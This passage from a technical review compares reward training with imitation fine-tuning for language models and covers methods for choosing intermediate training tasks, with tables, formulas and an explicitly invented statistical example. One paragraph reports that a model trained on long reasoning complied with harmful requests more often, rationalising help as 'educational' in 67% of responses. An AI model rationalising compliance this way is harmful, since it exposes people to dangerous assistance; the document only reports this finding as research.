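
Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The correct answers then get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

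A rule-based generator suits reward-based training because it can check every answer automatically. It can also mix in easy problems so the model gets some rewards early in training. Many generators produce questions and answers but no worked solutions, so the model has no solutions to imitate unless a person or another model writes some.

### From fictional people to real questions

A multi-hop question requires combining facts from several places. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether models can learn to do this from invented facts. Their main models were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini-reasoning. They trained each one with GRPO on 10,000 problems from one generator at a time.

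| Generator | Task |
|---|---|
| PhantomWiki | Answer questions such as "who is the nephew of the birdwatcher's friend?" from 25 articles about invented people |
| GSM-∞ | Solve word problems with 2 to 20 arithmetic operations |
| Family relationships | Work out how two people in an invented family are related |
| Knights and knaves | Work out who always lies and who always tells the truth |

They then tested the models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, CofCA and SynthWorlds-RM. Each question came with the text needed to answer it and some irrelevant paragraphs. Reward training on generated problems improved scores on all five. Training on PhantomWiki raised the smallest model's F1 scores by 56% to 131%, but these percentages are large partly because the model started low (14 out of 100 on MuSiQue). Reward training on real multi-hop questions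 still worked better.

Kabra and colleagues compared the two training methods on GSM-∞, which supplies worked solutions.

| Model and test | Before | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, GSM-∞ (% correct) | 2.4 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| 0.6 billion weights, HotpotQA (F1) | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| 1.7 billion weights, GSM-∞ (% correct) | 13.5 | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| 1.7 billion weights, HotpotQA (F1) | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

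Kabra and colleagues conclude that imitation does not transfer. Imitation did raise the smaller model's HotpotQA score by 4 points, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain could be chance. The clearest evidence for reward training is that the same model scored 8 points lower on HotpotQA after imitation than after reward training, even though imitation made it better at the synthetic task. The comparison covers only two small models and solutions from a single program.

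### New rules, and abilities outside mathematics

The best-known comparison is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the player must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, navigating city streets, the directions changed from compass points in training to left and right in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Imitation and reward training used the same amount of computation and started from the same model, which already had some imitation training.

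| Test with the new rule | Starting model | More imitation | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text (% solved) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images (% solved) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text (% of steps correct) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images (% of steps correct) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The harm from imitation is more striking than the benefit from reward training, especially in navigation. The reward-trained models could also revise an answer after feedback from the checker. Reward training raised the text card-game score under the new rule by 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts, but by 0.5 points when it had only one. Reward training helped more when the images changed but the rule stayed the same. For models trained on routes in New York and tested in other cities, scores rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reward training and fell to 11.1% with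 imitation.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published models and found that gains in maths transferred better to other abilities in models trained with rewards than in those trained by imitation. Because the models differed in many other ways, they then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems, once by imitation and once with rewards. The imitation model copied correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, including its long reasoning. Each figure in the table is an average over four tests.

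| Type of test | Base model | Imitation | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reward-trained model's average on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Most of the improvement in other reasoning comes from one planning test, ACPBench, on which the base model scored 10.7 and both trained models scored above 65. On the other three tests, imitation raised the average from 36.6 to 37.5, while reward training raised it to 46.2.

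Some of the drops in score after imitation training may come from badly formatted answers. On HaluEval, where the model judges whether a text contains made-up claims, the score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Guessing yes or no would score far higher, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format. A little training on the target task might fix this.

Huan and colleagues also report a transferability index, which is the relative gain on other tasks divided by the relative gain in mathematics. This ratio can be misleading. A second imitation model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, scored 742 for other reasoning, compared with 80 for the reward-trained model, mainly because it gained so little in mathematics.

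Rewards don't guarantee good transfer either, as the opposite results for Qwen3 and Gemma-3 after training on identical maths data showed.

### Is the problem imitation or its data?

Several groups have argued that these comparisons gave imitation poor data or too little training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame fixed prompts, because a model can learn to ignore instructions that are the same in every training example.

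The study tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After imitation training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt required it to write moves as numbers instead of words such as "up". When the prompt still required numbers but the checker accepted only the old words, the model solved 93%, so it could still play the game but was ignoring the new instruction.

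The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates, in percent, after different kinds of training.

| Training | Sokoban, moves as numbers | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Card game, face cards as 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, answers only | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| Imitation, answers only, varied prompts | 89 | 9 | 7 |
| Imitation, worked reasoning | 80 | 28 | 86 |
| Imitation, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 98 | 40 | 89 |
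| Reward training | 69 | 10 | 80 |

Varying the prompts solved the problem with renamed moves but hardly helped with the card-game rule that Chu and colleagues had used. The improvement there came from worked reasoning, which was written by a Qwen3-8B model already trained with rewards on the same tasks, so imitation was partly passing on the benefits of reward training. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

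Another explanation is that imitation shows the model too few ways of solving each problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that their reward training used eight attempts per problem, while imitation usually uses one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 general reasoning tasks. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation scored lower with one solution per problem, came close with 39,000 correct solutions, and matched reward training after they added about 98,000 incorrect ones. They suggest that incorrect solutions still contain useful steps.

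They also had a language model label the methods in the solutions, and found 138, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often in other subjects. For a simplified one-layer network with K methods per question, they prove that imitation generalises to methods that appear often enough in training. If the test requires only methods that each make up at most 1/K of the training solutions, imitation gets at most half the answers right.

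The best imitation model did better than reward training, but 90% of its data came from the reward-trained model, so the result shows that imitation can pass on what reward training found, not that it can work without reward training. Formatting problems may also affect these averages. After training on solutions from Qwen3-14B, the model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would score about 10. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also traces the gap to the training data and proposes filtering that data.

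Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that many imitation runs stop too early. They used the same base model as Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base, and found similarly weak transfer after one pass through 20,480 maths problems. Scores on many other subjects fell at first, then recovered. After eight passes, the coding score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 and the science score from 44.1 to 63.3. Repetition mattered more than variety. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave a science score of 59.9, compared with 46.8 for one pass through 20,000.

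Longer training didn't help every model. The 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model gained little or got worse. Data quality also mattered. Training the 14-billion-weight model to copy short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered its coding score to 20.4.

After training on long reasoning, models also complied with harmful requests more often. In 67% of responses, the 14-billion-parameter model rationalized helping, for example by calling the request educational. That figure was 31% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, and 6% for the base model.

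Ren and colleagues also compared imitation with GRPO on the same problems, with the same number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests, although the two methods used different amounts of computation.

### Training on puzzles and games

Puzzles are an attractive intermediate task because a program can generate and check them without any knowledge of the target subject. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) used reward training on seven kinds of puzzle, including sudoku and magic squares. The model's average score on seven maths benchmarks rose from 44.5 to 48.2 without any maths training.

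The gain comes entirely from three benchmarks. The score on questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, rose from 33.0 to 47.3. AIME24 and AMC23 have only 30 and 40 questions, so their gains of 6.7 and 7.5 points represent two and three more correct answers. Scores on GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva fell slightly.

Training only on zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, did not transfer. The average fell to 44.0, but the drop was too small to show harm.

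The benefit of a game can also depend on the model. Ren and colleagues trained models to imitate long solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The solutions contain a lot of checking and trial and error, but only basic arithmetic.

| Test | Qwen3-14B, before → after | InternLM2.5-20B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8 → 91.5 | 53.7 → 54.5 |
| AIME24 | 14.7 → 41.7 | 1.7 → 2.3 |
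| Coding | 37.5 → 43.8 | 17.6 → 22.1 |
| Following instructions | 64.2 → 61.3 | 51.1 → 39.6 |

InternLM was larger but started out weaker at mathematics. Ren and colleagues suggest that a habit of searching and checking helps only a model that already knows enough mathematics to use it.

### A new skill, or a habit of longer answers?

Countdown solutions are long, so the Qwen3 model might have improved just by writing more before answering. Training it to copy real maths solutions without the long reasoning raised its MATH500 score only to 82.4 and its AIME24 score to 17.0, well below its scores after Countdown. The reasoning process therefore matters, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model improved because its reasoning was better or because it was longer.

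Answer length alone seems a poor explanation for the changes in scores. During training on long maths solutions, answers tended to be longest when scores were lowest, and they became shorter as scores recovered. Smaller models kept writing longer answers but gained less. A more direct test would be to make the original model write equally long answers.

Models trained with reward can also develop habits that no one showed them. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that a model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles began to explore alternatives and check its conclusions, although the training data contained no examples of either.

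Kabra and colleagues tested whether the gains came from learning the answer format by rewarding models only for putting their answer between the required markers. On HotpotQA, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 2 to 43, so much of that model's improvement could come from formatting. The smallest Qwen3 model rose only from 36 to 38, compared with 48 after training on GSM-∞. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 59 to 64, more than half of its gain from GSM-∞. They treat both Qwen3 results as no improvement, but the evidence for a new skill is much stronger in the smaller model.

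Other results also suggest that the models learned a skill. The Qwen3 models improved on new synthetic problems harder than any they had trained on. The smallest model's reasoning on MuSiQue and CofCA also contained the correct intermediate answers more often, although longer reasoning could have the same effect because it has more chances to mention them.

### Staying close to the original model

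Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that reward training causes less forgetting because it changes the model's answers less. They measure the change on problems from the new task using KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

change = average over problems x of Σ_y p₀(y | x) log [p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)]

Here p₀ is the original model, p is the trained model and the sum is over possible answers y. This requires no data from the older tasks.

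Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to one correct solution, 0.1 to another and 0.5 to wrong answers. Reward training strengthens the correct solutions the model already produces, so ideally their probabilities would rise to 0.8 and 0.2. If every worked example uses the rarer solution, imitation pushes that solution's probability towards 1. Both models would end up always right, but the KL divergence from the original model would be about 0.7 nats after reward training and 2.3 nats after imitation.

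Those two figures weight the answers by the new model's probabilities, the reverse of the formula above. The researchers' theorem also uses this direction and shows that, under simplifying assumptions, reward training reaches the always-correct model closest to the original. In a toy experiment, both directions predicted forgetting well.

In the main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the reward-trained models kept more of their older abilities. KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models. In the toy experiment, a small network learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. There, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained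 34 to 58%.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from changing what the model imitates. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the fully correct labels that would change the network least. Imitating those labels caused less forgetting than reward training did, and imitating a reward-trained model caused about as much as reward training. So reward training's advantage seems to come from the answers the model learns rather than the training method. This fits the finding by Hou and colleagues that solutions from a reward-trained copy of the same model transferred better than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

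Staying close to the original model can explain why a model keeps its old abilities, but not why its HotpotQA score rises, since an unchanged model would score the same as before. Lin and colleagues also found that varying the prompts helped more with new instructions than penalising movement away from the original model did. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why larger changes do more damage, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

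### What remains after training on the target?

The results above on multi-hop questions, puzzles and transfer from mathematics all come from models tested without further training on the target task. The closest match to intermediate fine-tuning is *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), in which a model first learned to imitate reasoning about knights-and-knaves puzzles, then trained with rewards on 100 problems from the MATH dataset. It gained 20.7 points within 100 steps, considerably more than the same model without the puzzle stage. Each condition was run only once.

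The length of an imitation stage can determine whether later reward training works. In the text card game, Chu and colleagues found that reward training failed without prior imitation training, because the base model's rambling answers made it impossible to assign rewards. When they started from a model with too much imitation training, reward training could not restore its performance under the new rule.

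*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports mixed evidence on imitation before reward training. The imitation stage tends to help weak base models and can harm strong ones. Early imitation checkpoints can be better starting points for reward training than later ones, and a higher score after imitation does not guarantee a better final result. Some methods seemed to beat the plain two-stage procedure of imitation followed by reward training only because of software bugs, and the plain procedure did better once researchers fixed the bugs.

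The equivalent experiment for reward training on synthetic problems still seems to be missing. One could train a model on PhantomWiki and then on HotpotQA, and compare it with a model trained only on HotpotQA with the same total compute.

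## How should one choose an intermediate task and test whether it helped?

The only sure way to find the best intermediate task is to try them all, but this quickly takes too much compute. With m candidates and n targets, it requires m intermediate runs and m × n target runs, and each additional random seed repeats them all. Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021), in *What to Pre-Train on?*, tested 42 candidates on 11 targets with five restarts each, for a total of 2,310 target runs.

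A poor choice of intermediate task can also hurt performance on the target task. Poth and colleagues trained adapters, small modules added to a frozen model, and limited each target task to 1,000 examples. With RoBERTa, intermediate training improved the target score for 53% of the task pairs and lowered it for 44%. Training on SNLI before DROP cut the DROP score from 43.4 to 14.7.

Studies differ on how often intermediate tasks help. Choshen, Venezian and colleagues, in *Where to start?* (2022), found that only about one in six fine-tuned models made a better starting point than the pre-trained model. Schulte, Hamborg and Akbik, in *Less is More* (2024), found that most intermediate tasks helped on seven of their eight target tasks. Schulte and colleagues cut every target to 1,000 examples, while Choshen and colleagues used the usual training sets, which may explain part of the difference.

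### Measuring what a choice costs

A selection method ranks the candidates, and the user then tries the top few. Regret measures how much the user loses by not trying the rest:

regret@k = (best score with any candidate − best score with the top k) / best score with any candidate

For example, ranking candidates by data size put ReCoRD first in Poth and colleagues' experiments. Training on ReCoRD before RTE gave a score of 71.4, while the best candidate, an entailment dataset called ANLI, gave 84.4. The regret@1 is therefore (84.4 − 71.4) / 84.4, or about 15%.

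Zero regret does not guarantee a gain, because the formula leaves out the option of skipping the intermediate stage. In Choshen and colleagues' main experiment, none of the 22 intermediate datasets raised the score on WSC or WNLI, so even a perfect ranking would not have helped on those tasks.

Many studies also report NDCG, which grades the whole ranking and gives most weight to the top. It divides the following sum for the predicted order by the same sum for the ideal order:

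Σᵢ (2^(score of the candidate at rank i) − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

If scores are on a 100-point scale, one extra point doubles a candidate's weight in NDCG. NDCG values are hard to compare between studies, since a random ranking scored 47% in Poth and colleagues' experiments and 78% in Lin and colleagues' 2024 study of task selection.

### From data size to trial runs

Data size, the simplest guide, was as unreliable here as in the 2020 comparisons. Intermediate training on ReCoRD lowered RoBERTa's score on six of the 11 target tasks that Poth and colleagues tested. Choshen and colleagues varied the amount of intermediate data and found that more of it magnified the effect, whether helpful or harmful. More data from MNLI or ANLI helped, and more from QQP or MultiRC did more harm.

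The form of the task is a better guide. Poth and colleagues divided tasks into classification, multiple choice, question answering and word labelling. Intermediate tasks of the same form as the target transferred better on all 11 targets, and tasks of a different form lowered the average score on eight. Moving same-form tasks to the top of a ranking of candidates improved the ranking in 77 of 99 cases. Lin and colleagues found that task type was no guide, but their types were narrower. For example, they treated paraphrase and sentiment as separate types, though both are classification.

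One can also compare the datasets' contents using text embeddings. Vu and colleagues ran every example through plain BERT and averaged the resulting vectors over each dataset. They then ranked candidate datasets by cosine similarity to the target dataset, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Poth and colleagues also tried Sentence-BERT, a model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Neither version uses the labels, so a set of film reviews gets the same embedding whether the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion or name the film's genre.

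Vu and colleagues' task embeddings use the labels. They are based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight.

1. Fine-tune BERT on the task.
2. For each of the n training examples, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, compute the gradient of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) with respect to the weights θ, leaving out the output layer.
3. Combine the gradients into the matrix

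F = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇θ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) · ∇θ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)ᵀ

4. Keep only the diagonal, because the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. Entry j is the average squared gradient for weight j:

Fⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) / ∂θⱼ)²

5. Rank the candidates by the cosine similarity between their diagonals and the target's.

According to *Analysis and Prediction of NLP Models Via Task Embeddings* (2021), the reasoning behind this is that similar tasks should depend on similar features. Vu and colleagues ranked the candidates separately for each component of BERT, then merged the rankings. The table shows the average rank, out of 32, that they gave to the candidate that was actually best when targets had 1,000 examples. A random order would average 16.5.

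| Target | Data size | Text embedding | Fisher embedding | Text and Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Word labelling | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

For classification, a user would often have to try eight or more candidates to include the best one.

A more direct method is a short trial. Poth and colleagues fine-tuned every intermediate model for one pass through the target's 1,000 examples, then ranked the models by their scores. The next table compares the methods by average regret, in percent. It also gives each method's computation relative to that of text embeddings, assuming the candidates' embeddings already exist.

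| Ranking method | RoBERTa, top 1 / best of top 3 | BERT, top 1 / best of top 3 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.1 / 7.7 | 12.1 / 7.5 | none |
| Data size | 15.6 / 12.9 | 15.2 / 12.0 | none |
| Text embedding | 4.9 / 3.3 | 3.0 / 1.2 | 1 |
| Sentence-BERT embedding | 4.5 / 1.6 | 3.1 / 0.6 | 1 |
| Fisher embedding | 18.2 / 5.8 | 3.5 / 1.8 | 30 |
| Short trial runs | 4.0 / 3.3 | 4.5 / 3.8 | 125 |

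Fisher embeddings worked for BERT, but for RoBERTa the task they ranked first was worse than a random choice. Poth and colleagues recommend sentence embeddings as the best trade-off between performance and compute. Trial runs are better than their average regret suggests, however, because two question-answering targets account for 97% of that regret with RoBERTa. On the other nine targets, the trials nearly always found the best candidate or one almost as good. Trial runs are probably worth the compute when there are only a handful of candidates.

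Later work reduced the computation needed to produce task embeddings. *Efficiently Tuned Parameters are Task Embeddings* (2022) uses the weights of small added modules as the embedding and reports better predictions than earlier methods on 22 tasks. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) estimates Fisher information from the running average of squared gradients that optimisers such as Adam already keep. Both the estimate and the true Fisher information ranked intermediate tasks better than data size did.

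### Searching a thousand datasets

Schulte and colleagues ran the largest test, with 1,553 source datasets from the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Two of the best methods, LEEP and LogME, run the target's examples through every intermediate model. LEEP measures how well the intermediate model's old labels predict the target's labels, and LogME measures how well a linear model can predict the target's labels from the intermediate model's internal vectors. Both require a copy of every intermediate model, which takes up about a terabyte for this collection.

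To avoid this, Schulte and colleagues approximated each intermediate model with a linear map from plain BERT's vector for a text to the fine-tuned model's vector. The user runs the target's examples through BERT once, applies each map and calculates LogME on the results. This cut storage by a factor of 278 and time by a factor of about 10.

| Method | Classification, regret@1 / regret@5 | Regression, regret@1 / regret@5 |
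|---|---|---|
| LogME | 2.9 / 0.1 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| LogME with linear maps | 6.9 / 1.9 | 10.5 / 4.7 |
| Text embedding | 8.0 / 6.7 | 7.3 / 11.1 |
| Fisher embedding | 15.3 / 13.1 | 7.4 / 3.0 |

Regression targets are tasks whose answer is a number, such as a similarity score. For three of the eight targets, the intermediate task ranked first by the linear-map method brought either no significant gain or a slight loss. Schulte and colleagues therefore advise using a ranking to shortlist candidates and then testing them.

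These regrets may be somewhat too high, because the best of 1,553 scores is partly due to luck. If all the candidates were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would still be more than three points above the average.

### Does the best candidate stay the best?

Lin and colleagues tested selection methods on 13 intermediate tasks and 10 target tasks, with three random seeds for each intermediate-target pair. They used prompt tuning, which freezes T5-base's weights and trains 100 vectors placed before the input. The trained vectors also serve as a task embedding.

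On COPA, the best intermediate task was MultiRC with one seed, a sentence-similarity task with another and QQP with a third. The relative gains from these tasks were 7.7%, 16.9% and 26.8%, respectively. If the best task changes with the seed, no selection method can predict it reliably, and researchers who run each pair of intermediate and target tasks only once will mistake some of this noise for a property of the tasks.

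Selection also added little here. The average score without an intermediate stage was 77.2. Choosing the intermediate task at random raised it by 0.4 points, choosing the largest dataset by 0.5, choosing by sentence embeddings by 0.7, and choosing by prompt embeddings by 0.9. Trying the three tasks ranked highest by prompt embeddings raised it by 1.0. Lin and colleagues later compared the prompts vector by vector instead of averaging them first. This improved NDCG from 81.9% to 82.5%, but they chose the best of several training lengths for the 82.5% figure.

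### Can one ranking serve every target?

Choshen and colleagues argue that users can mostly skip searching for a separate starting model for each target, because a model that is a good starting point for one target tends to be good for others. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 22 English classification datasets and used the same datasets as targets, with five seeds. They also tested 66 RoBERTa models from Hugging Face on 14 targets.

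They ranked the models once for all targets by freezing each one, training a new output layer on MNLI, and comparing how well this worked. The table shows how many points a user would lose compared with trying every model.

| Models | Top-ranked model, average / worst target | Best of top three, average / worst target |
|---|---|---|
| 22 made by the researchers | 0.4 / 2.1 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| 66 from Hugging Face | 2.3 / 12.0 | 0.3 / 1.6 |

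The first row is partly circular because MNLI was the best intermediate dataset, and a model already fine-tuned on MNLI is bound to do well on an MNLI test. In the second row, which is better evidence, the user needs to try three models.

Even MNLI didn't help most targets by much. It raised the score on 11 of the other 21, and three small datasets (COPA, CB and RTE) account for almost 90% of its average gain. The case for a fixed ranking is therefore that the top-ranked models bring large gains on a few sensitive targets and seldom do much harm elsewhere.

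Similarity between source and target had a weaker effect. Models trained on Twitter data gained 0.5 points on Twitter targets and lost 0.4 on general ones, but entailment models gained more on general targets (1.3) than on entailment targets (0.6). Choshen and colleagues could predict the gains fairly well without any term for a particular pair:

predicted gain = (b + t) · t′

Here b is a number for the intermediate model, and t and t′ are numbers for the target. Shuffling the gains raised the mean squared error from 4.2 to 9.6.

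Choshen and colleagues studied only classification, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the success of text embeddings. In Poth and colleagues' results with RoBERTa, ANLI was the best intermediate task for RTE and BoolQ, which are both classification tasks. The second version of SQuAD was best for both question-answering targets, and labelling tasks were best for both labelling targets. Similarity methods may work largely by separating these three forms of task. If so, a fixed ranking of intermediate tasks within each form might work about as well, though neither study tested this.

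A ranking of intermediate tasks also does not reliably carry over from one model family to another. The average gains from different intermediate tasks did not correlate between RoBERTa, BERT and T5, although MNLI ranked first in all three. However, the same target tasks were sensitive to intermediate training across these models. A practical first step is therefore to try one strong intermediate model, and to stop searching if it makes little difference.

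### Selection for large language models

Recent methods for large models mostly choose a mixture of training data rather than a single intermediate task. Siboni and Rostami turned their regression on task mixtures into a selection method. For each target type, they fitted the equation

target accuracy = μ + Σ βₛ zₛ

where zₛ is 1 if type s is in the mixture and 0 if not, and βₛ is its estimated effect. They kept the types with a positive β. Before training on the chosen mixtures, they recorded their predictions of the gain over using every type. These were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for predicting no change.

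On the two neuroscience targets where the choice of mixture mattered most, the chosen mixtures beat those selected by text similarity by 3 to 16 points. Text similarity doesn't show whether a source is harmful, and in four of eight cases the similarity method included the most harmful type. Just 24 runs, or about 22 GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter model, gave nearly the full benefit. A simpler method, training on each type alone and ranking the types by their score on the target, came within 3 points of the chosen mixtures on the neuroscience targets. The chosen mixtures lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 2.4 points on average.

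The mixture chosen with the largest Qwen3 model beat the full set in 11 of 12 tests on smaller Qwen3 models, but this benefit may not carry over to other model families. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), data selected with a Qwen model did no better than a simple stratified sample on Llama-3.2-3B in five paired runs (p = 0.45). Selection did beat the stratified sample after the researchers recalculated the value of each example on Llama (p = 0.007).

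Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured the risk of harm in nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on a task in one language, scores on the same task in another language fell by at least a point in 7% of cases, and scores on a different task in the same language fell by at least a point in 11%. The target mattered more than the source or the model, as Choshen and colleagues had found with smaller models.

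*Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) selects examples by the neurons they activate. Selecting for maths or code helped on many other tasks, while selecting for the multilingual questions in TyDiQA sometimes lowered scores on other tasks. Larger models should also be checked for harm, because in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025), gains from transfer between tasks grew with model size, but drops in performance showed no consistent trend.

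### A fair test

Whatever method produces the shortlist, only training on the target can show whether an intermediate task helps. A fair comparison needs the following.

1. Write the plan first. It should name the main measure, the out-of-domain test and the rule for failed runs, so that no one can choose them to suit the results.
2. Tune both arms equally. If the intermediate arm gets to try five candidates with three learning rates each, plain fine-tuning should get 15 attempts too.
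3. Use at least five seeds, and train a new intermediate model for each one.
4. Report every score, the mean, the best and the number of degenerate runs.
5. Add an arm with a control task that has the same amount of data.
6. Add an arm that spends the same extra computation on target data or general text.
7. Test the winning candidate again with new seeds and on data that played no part in choosing it.

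Each repeat of the experiment needs a new intermediate model, because repeating only the target stage misses random variation from the intermediate stage. Choshen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI 20 times. All 20 models scored between 86.5 and 87.5 on MNLI, but their average scores on later target tasks ranged from 74.5 to 79 and did not correlate with their MNLI scores.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation is two points in both arms, about what Zhang and colleagues found on RTE, and the arms are uncorrelated, then five seeds per arm give a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points for the difference between the arms. Twenty seeds per arm narrow it to about ±1.3 points.

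Matching the computation is impractical when the target dataset is tiny. Three passes through MNLI process as many examples as about 470 passes through RTE, which is more than anyone would run. In such cases, it is better to use the extra computation to train on general text, or to run plain fine-tuning with more seeds and settings and choose the best model on development data.

Retesting matters because the candidate with the highest score got it partly by luck. If ten candidates are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

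### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests an intermediate task for a classifier with two equally common labels. Under the plan, a run that scores below 55 counts as failed, and the researcher then runs one more seed in both arms. In each pair, the two arms start with the same output-layer weights and the same order of target examples. All scores in this example are invented.

| Seed | In-domain, plain | In-domain, with stage | Difference | Out-of-domain, plain | Out-of-domain, with stage | Difference |
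|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4 | 80.1 | +1.7 | 64.9 | 65.5 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 77.0 | 79.8 | +2.8 | 66.2 | 64.8 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 79.1 | 80.2 | +1.1 | 63.8 | 64.7 | +0.9 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 50.6 | −27.3 | 65.1 | 50.2 | −14.9 |
| 5 | 78.3 | 80.4 | +2.1 | 65.5 | 63.9 | −1.6 |
| 6 (extra) | 77.7 | 79.0 | +1.3 | 64.6 | 65.1 | +0.5 |

Over the first five seeds, the intermediate stage lowers the in-domain mean by 3.9 points, and a paper that reported only this average would call it harmful. But the loss comes entirely from seed 4, which failed. With seed 6 in its place, the mean difference is +1.8 points. The 95% interval for n pairs is

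mean difference ± t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and t is 2.78 for five pairs. Here s is 0.68, so the interval runs from about +1.0 to +2.6. The stage improves successful runs, and the best run also rises, from 79.1 to 80.4. The researcher should still report the failure, since one failure in six runs against none in six is too little evidence to say whether the stage makes training less reliable.

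The gain doesn't appear out of domain. Over the same five successful pairs, the mean difference there is −0.2, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.3, so the stage could still add a point on new data. The researcher needs more seeds to tell whether the in-domain gain is larger. Subtracting the out-of-domain difference from the in-domain one for each seed gives a mean of 2.0, but the interval, from −0.3 to +4.3, includes zero. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs. If the out-of-domain test has just a few hundred examples, a different few hundred could move the result by another point or two.

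Finally, suppose the control task averages 79.0 in-domain and plain fine-tuning with the same extra computation averages 79.6. The intermediate stage, at 79.9, is then only 0.3 points ahead of training longer, so the researcher should train longer and skip the intermediate task.
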